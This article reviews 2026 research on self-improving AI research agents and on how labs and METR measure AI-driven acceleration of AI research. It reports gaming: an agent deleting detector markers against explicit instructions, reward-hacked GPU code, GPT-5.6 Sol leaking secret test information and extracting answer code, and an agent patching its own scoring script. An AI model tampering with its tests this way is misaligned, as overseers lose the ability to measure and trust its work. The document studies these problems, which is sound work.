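In a separate experiment, the researchers wanted the system to fix a problem with its underlying model, which sometimes wrote out an imaginary command and its result as text instead of running the command. They had the software add special markers to the record of every real command, and a detector checked for those markers in the model's own text, where they meant the model was imitating a command. One agent reduced the problem honestly and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another cheated by removing the markers, against explicit instructions, and got a perfect score after only two edits because the detector could no longer work. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agents, and they saw more cheating when the code was visible.

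### Hidden tests in AIDE²

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, separated the score an agent sees from the score that determines whether its code is kept. Their system, AIDE², comes from the company Weco AI and has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model or improving an algorithm, with a fixed dollar budget for each. It sees a public score for every solution it tries and submits one, which the system grades on private data. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code, and the system keeps a rewrite if its average private grade is the highest so far.

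In eight days the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 earned by an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. Across three runs, about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had a higher public score than the current agent, so a system that selected rewrites by public score could have accepted them.

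The research agent could not see the private grade, but the system used it to choose among many rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore also tested four agents on benchmarks that the system had not used to choose. Higher scores are better in every column.

| Agent | ALE-Bench (algorithms) | MLE-Bench (machine learning) | WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | FML-Bench (AI research) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
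| Starting agent | 1536 | 0.678 | 0.262 | 15.0 |
| After step 47 | 1713 | 0.730 | 0.798 | 19.7 |
| After step 85 (final) | 1790 | 0.722 | 0.793 | 19.9 |
| Engineers' agent | 1511 | 0.708 | 0.404 | 19.6 |

The final agent clearly beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, so most of the progress was real. The last two accepted rewrites are less convincing. They raised the private grade, but only ALE-Bench shows a clear gain after step 47.

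Reward hacking also fell, although the grade did not measure it. The researchers had agents speed up small pieces of graphics-chip code, then checked whether the gain survived when the code ran inside a real training program. The starting agent's code lost most of its gain or crashed in 55% of 38 cases, compared with 32% for the final agent. The final agent's instructions include a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score. This may have helped, but the experiment cannot show which rewrite was responsible.

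### How luck can look like progress

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to its code and tests each version on 200 tasks, but none of the changes affects its true pass rate of 50%. The standard error of one score is √(0.5 × 0.5/200), or 3.5 percentage points. The highest of 100 independent scores is on average about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate, so the system would report that its best version solves about 59% of tasks, a gain of nine points, even though nothing had improved.

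The lucky score can also block later progress. If the system compares new versions with that 59%, a change that raises the true pass rate to 55% will usually lose. Hu and Tang call this possible effect "lock-in". In practice, many changes make performance worse. In their experiments, after the first rewrite of a simple instruction, only 4% to 39% of further rewrites improved on the version they would replace.

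Luck probably accounts for part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot result. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used to select it but only 30.7% of the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14% on both. Three repeats of the process averaged 40.7%, apparently on the same 50 tasks. The repeats show that the process reliably finds high-scoring agents, but luck can still inflate each winner's score.

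Testing the winner on held-out tasks corrects this, but if the system uses the result to choose between versions, the next winner must be tested on new tasks. Zhang and colleagues could use their second benchmark as a fresh test. The agent selected on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the starting agent's rate. The gain was smaller for the agent selected on Polyglot, which solved 24.5% of SWE-bench, up from 20.0% for the starting agent.

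Running each version of the agent several times averages out the randomness in the model's answers, but not the error that comes from which tasks are in the test. Halving that error takes four times as many tasks.

The system can also require stronger evidence when it has tried many changes. If it accepts any score that a useless change would reach 5% of the time, about five of the 100 useless changes will pass. The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of changes tried, which raises the required score in the example from about 56% to about 62%. But a change with a true pass rate of 55% then has only a 3% chance of being accepted, down from about 41%.

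In *Statistical Gödel Machines*, Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of control to a whole series of self-modifications. Each change needs a statistical certificate instead of Schmidhuber's proof, and the process that confirms a change is separate from the one that proposes it. In *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, Gao, Qi and Cui (2026) argue that requiring a method to prevent even one mistake over the series is too strict. Their method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that make the system unacceptably worse.

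TRUST keeps a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and rises or falls with each test task. If a change is unacceptably harmful, the expected value of this measure never exceeds 1, so it has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100. Suppose the developer allows 10% of accepted changes to be harmful over ten rounds and divides this allowance equally among the rounds. In the first round, a change must reach 100 to be accepted. After one acceptance, the requirement falls to 50, because a mistake would make up a smaller share of the accepted changes. A language model can shift more of the allowance to changes that look promising. If it judges them wrongly, it wastes some of the allowance but cannot break the overall limit. The guarantee assumes that the developer has left enough margin for bias from reusing test tasks, which is hard to verify.

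On three benchmarks with two models, an average of 45.6% of accepted changes were harmful when the higher score was always accepted, compared with 2.8% for TRUST. TRUST also had the largest average final gain of the methods tested. Hu and Tang found that neither a threshold based on earlier results nor a second test on separate tasks gave better final performance than keeping the top scorer. The studies used different models, tasks and rules, so it is still unclear how much careful acceptance improves the final system, though the evidence that it can prevent harmful changes is stronger.

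These calculations don't help if the agent can alter the test, as the agent that removed the markers did. AIDE² had a milder version of this problem. One task's private scoring script failed every test case if a single case crashed, and the final agent included a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the flaw rather than exploiting it. But the patch shows that the agent's code could affect its own grading, and the repair may account for part of its higher grade. It would be safer to run the scoring on a separate machine that the agent cannot write to, and to have people approve any repairs.

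### Better at the task, or better at improving?

An agent can become better at its tasks without becoming better at improving itself. If each version scores two points higher than the last, performance rises but the ability to make improvements stays the same. For self-improvement to accelerate, later versions must find larger improvements or need less effort to find each one.

Zhang and colleagues assume that agents that get better at programming also get better at editing an agent's code, because such editing is itself a programming task. Their controls partly support this. The best score on SWE-bench was 39.0% when the original agent made every edit, compared with 50.0% in the full system, where improved agents did the editing. The full system also had a higher share of child agents that could still edit code, at 51.3% compared with 32.5%. But the share was also 32.5% in a version where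 agents edited themselves without an archive, so self-editing alone does not explain the difference.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption more directly by comparing each agent's score with the best score among its descendants. In the Darwin version's scores, the correlation between the two was 0.29 on SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent's score accounted for only about 8% and 15% of the variation in its best descendant's score.

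Some researchers propose judging an agent by the share of tests passed by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. Suppose each agent takes 60 tests. Agent A passes 30 and its two children pass 20 and 22, while agent B passes 24 and its children pass 33 and 36. A scores higher than B, but A's clade passes only 40% of its tests and B's passes 52%, so the system would more often choose B as the next parent. The clade's pass rate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score, even after the researchers left out the branch containing that descendant.

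Some of the advantage probably comes from having more data. A score from 60 tasks has a standard error of about 6.5 points. If the agents' true abilities varied by about as much, this noise alone would keep the correlation below roughly 0.7. Pooling a clade's results reduces the noise, whether or not they also reflect a separate ability to self-improve. A new agent has no descendants, so at first only its own score is available.

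With the same number of tests, the Huxley version's best agent solved 34 of 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin version's solved 32, a difference too small to show which is better. But the Huxley version used less than half the computing time. In a longer run, its best agent solved 40.1% of the tasks it had not already seen from a related benchmark, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent.

Srikanth and colleagues asked whether an improved agent was better at making improvements. In the main AIDE² run, the engineers' agent made all the rewrites, so the agent being improved never edited itself. For what they call the "ignition test", they took the research agent from step 47 and had both a copy of itself and the engineers' agent try to improve it further. Each made three runs of 50 steps. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the engineers' agent. The improved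 agent got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while the engineers' agent took about 40, but the runs varied so much that the researchers call the result inconclusive.

So the agent that beat the engineers' version on all four outside benchmarks was not measurably better at improving agents. The test also doesn't show whether it was better at this than the agent AIDE² started with, because that starting agent never took the editing role. Settling either question would require many more runs and testing each run's final agent on fresh tasks, which Srikanth and colleagues considered too expensive.

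Most of these systems also leave part of the improvement process fixed. The Darwin version cannot change how it chooses parents or maintains its archive. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions two systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, that can also edit the procedure for making changes. In their survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), Hao Wu, Fan Xu and colleagues conclude that, in limited settings, some systems have improved how they produce later updates, but that existing studies do not show that self-improvement reliably accelerates.

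## How AI companies measure progress when AI does the research

AI companies face the same question on a much larger scale, because AI now does much of their research work. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the new code in Anthropic's production systems, and that engineers shipped eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic admits that the eightfold increase "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

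Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated how much the extra code increases a researcher's total output (Kwa, 2026). In all his economic models, output more than doubles if each line is as useful as one written before 2025. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked his mathematics, but no other person did.

More code doesn't necessarily lead to better models, so companies also test their models' research skills, have models rate how much of the work AI is leading, and let outsiders examine their records.

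### OpenAI's tests of research skill

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes five tests of skills that a model would need to improve AI systems. In one, the model tries to fix 41 real bugs that took OpenAI's researchers hours or days to solve. In the others, it has to write fast low-level code for OpenAI's hardware, speed up the training of a small language model, adapt base models to do well on a chosen benchmark, and solve 72 machine-learning competition problems.

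The tests use different scales. The training-speed score is the share of the baseline training time that the model saves, so 100% would mean training in no time at all. The best human solution scores 72.4%. When the model trains a base model, its score is

(*S* − *S*_base)/(*S*_instruct − *S*_base), limited to the range from 0 to 1.

Here *S* is the trained model's benchmark result, *S*_base is the result before training, and *S*_instruct is the result of an existing instruction-following version. In the competitions, the score is a percentile rank among strong solutions that OpenAI generated with extra computation.

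OpenAI combines the results into a "recursive self-improvement" index, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.2 points higher than GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. The system card's text does not give the weight of each test. If all five count equally, the increase could come from gaining 16.2 points on every test, or 81 points on one and none on the others. Equal gains on the same test can also represent different amounts of progress. Raising the training-speed score from 50% to 60% shortens the remaining training time by a fifth, while raising it from 80% to 90% cuts that time in half.

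The individual tests are more informative than the total. Sol solved more of the research bugs than GPT-5.5 but still failed to solve many difficult ones. When it trained other models, it often relied on a few strategies. With more reasoning, it sometimes optimised too narrowly for the benchmark, which also made the results worse. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below its "High" threshold for self-improvement, and warns that speeding up one small training run does not show that a model could design and run a very large one.

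Before the model starts, OpenAI's staff choose the tasks and baselines and decide what score would be worrying. They had already solved the bugs, so the test cannot show whether a model would find one they had missed. A language model also helps with the scoring by checking for cheating when Sol trains other models, and any attempt it classes as cheating gets a zero.

OpenAI introduced this set of tests with GPT-5.6. It had dropped one older test because models were approaching the maximum score, and another because some of its problems were impossible under the test conditions. Replacing such tests is sensible, but it makes long-term comparisons harder. Agents in the competition test see their test-set results on up to three submissions, so the final scores may include some of the selection error that affects self-editing agents.

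### Anthropic's models rate who led the work

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how much of their AI research AI systems perform, how well people oversee AI agents, and how companies divide their computing power. It estimated that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research and development in August (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), up from under 1% in February. Anthropic based these estimates on ratings by its own models, so they are a form of self-evaluation.

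Such ratings can be wrong even if the model is not biased in its own favor. Suppose it labels each piece of work as led by Claude or by a person, and mislabels 5% of each kind. If it labeled 26% of the work as led by Claude, the true share would be (26 − 5)/(95 − 5), or about 23%.

The February figure, which was below 1%, is somewhat reassuring. If the model had misclassified 5% of the work people led as led by Claude, the figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. That kind of error must therefore have been rare, at least if Anthropic used the same method in both months.

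But the error rate could have risen since then, because leadership is a matter of degree. When Claude did little, most cases were probably clear. Once a person chooses the question and Claude plans and runs the experiments, who counts as the leader depends on the definition the model applies. A small change in that definition could reclassify many projects.

Self-preference could also inflate the estimate, since Chae and colleagues found that models gave higher scores to work labelled as their own. If the rating relies on Claude's account of a project, it will miss any human decisions that the account leaves out.

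The best check would be to have people who know the projects rate a random sample of them without seeing the model's ratings. As in Dorner and colleagues' theorem, the size of that sample would limit the precision of the estimate, however many projects the model rated. Anthropic plans to have evaluators from several outside organisations monitor these measures, with access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams.

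Human estimates can also be wrong. In a March 2026 survey, 130 Anthropic employees gave a median estimate that the model Mythos Preview had increased their output fourfold. Anthropic thinks the true figure is lower, according to The Decoder. METR (2026) was more critical of the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, finding that it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and question framing, and because people are poor at estimating how much AI speeds them up.

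Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement more directly. It took 129 moments when its researchers had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked its models what to do next. In 64% of cases, Mythos Preview suggested a better step than the researcher had taken, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 4.5, released six months earlier. Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, which made them easy to beat, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than they do.

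Even an accurate figure for the share of work that Claude leads would not show that the work was good or that research had sped up. To know that, companies have to measure how quickly the resulting models improve.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) tried to measure how much AI research at Anthropic had sped up. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the assessment in detail.

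The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The original index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is the same function as in direct preference optimisation. If α is 1, a model with a capability equal to the difficulty scores 50%. One more point of capability raises the score to 73%, and a second raises it to 88%. Researchers estimate all these quantities together, which lets them compare models that took different tests.

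METR found that Anthropic's models had gained capability 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds about as much uncertainty as the statistical error. Overall, METR judged that the pace of progress had roughly doubled on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

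Adding Anthropic's recent unreleased models raises this estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting acceleration more convincing. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump in capability with no lasting change in pace. METR had the unreleased models' benchmark scores but not unrestricted access to the models themselves (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*), so the outside assessment still depended partly on the company's own measurements.

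When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make comparisons between them misleading.

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's help would be about 1.18 times as fast, so AI would be multiplying the pace by about 1.6. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the acceleration, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

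Readers cannot fully check these conclusions and have to take METR's expert opinion about the role of AI largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, but it also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

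METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described a large speed-up from AI that was still less than twofold. The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more.

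Companies tie safety decisions to such figures. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

METR is best known for its "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Understanding AI, METR hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took people about eight hours. GPT-2 had a time horizon of about two seconds, and GPT-5 had one of about three hours.

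The method becomes less precise as models improve, because there are fewer long tasks and timing people on them is expensive. Cotra, who works at METR, described the problem in March in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The model could do almost all of the tasks in the test, and for many of the longest ones METR had guessed the human times instead of measuring them.

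Cheating makes progress even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same software. In one task, Sol hid code in a trial submission to reveal information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. Sol's measured result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

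| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| Counted as success | more than 270 | not given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. More attempts would not fix this, because people would still have to decide whether to count a trick as a failure, a success or no evidence. METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

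In November, METR published its next set of results on public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement than at coding.

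One of the new tasks was to design evaluations of AI models. METR's researchers reviewed the designs and found none of them useful. This result bears directly on whether an AI can judge its own improvement, because a system that ran its own research would need to design tests to find out whether its successors were better. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. However, METR tested only public models, and companies have stronger ones.

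People have to grade open-ended tasks. Human grading covers skills that automatic tests miss, but it is slow, and graders may disagree. It also becomes less reliable when the work is too difficult for them to assess.

### What the sceptics dispute

In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI is speeding up AI research but doubts that this will lead to explosive growth. He argues that explosive growth would require models to keep improving themselves, with each generation bringing larger gains than the last and no efficiency lost along the way. He expects growing complexity to cause such losses, making progress closer to linear than exponential.

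His first reason is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. The best researchers make many ideas work together, often to gain the last 1% to 3% of performance without damaging the model's other abilities. A better score also may not make a model more useful.

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, responds to METR's study. Because developers use reinforcement learning to train models on tasks that a program can check, he expects the models to do well on similar benchmarks without necessarily gaining the other abilities that research requires. He cites an experiment in which agents tried to answer the research questions from unpublished papers, and the human researchers graded their attempts. The agents could handle much of the engineering, but they persisted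 with approaches that had clearly failed.

METR's evidence does not contradict this, because its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But the study does weaken the stronger sceptical claim that automating narrow tasks cannot speed up AI development much. If METR's guess about AI's role is right, help with coding and experiments has already made a large difference, even though models still lack good judgement about which research to pursue. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the result probably doesn't just reflect what its staff already believed.

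The study cannot show whether the acceleration will continue, because METR compared one period before October 2025 with one after it. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on the index, and AI assistance raised this to 19. If the increase happens only once, they will keep gaining 19 points a year. If better models speed up research by the same factor again, they will gain 36 points the next year. The difference between the two periods METR compared would be the same in either case.

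Mowshowitz thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which favours Mowshowitz's view over Lambert's. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't assess how thorough it was.

A more direct test would resemble Srikanth and colleagues' ignition test. Several research teams would work on similar projects with the same computing budget, some using the latest model and others using the one before it. The projects could include choosing a research question and deciding when to abandon it. Independent experts would grade the results without knowing which model each team used. Repeating the test with each new model would show whether the speedup from one model to the next is growing.
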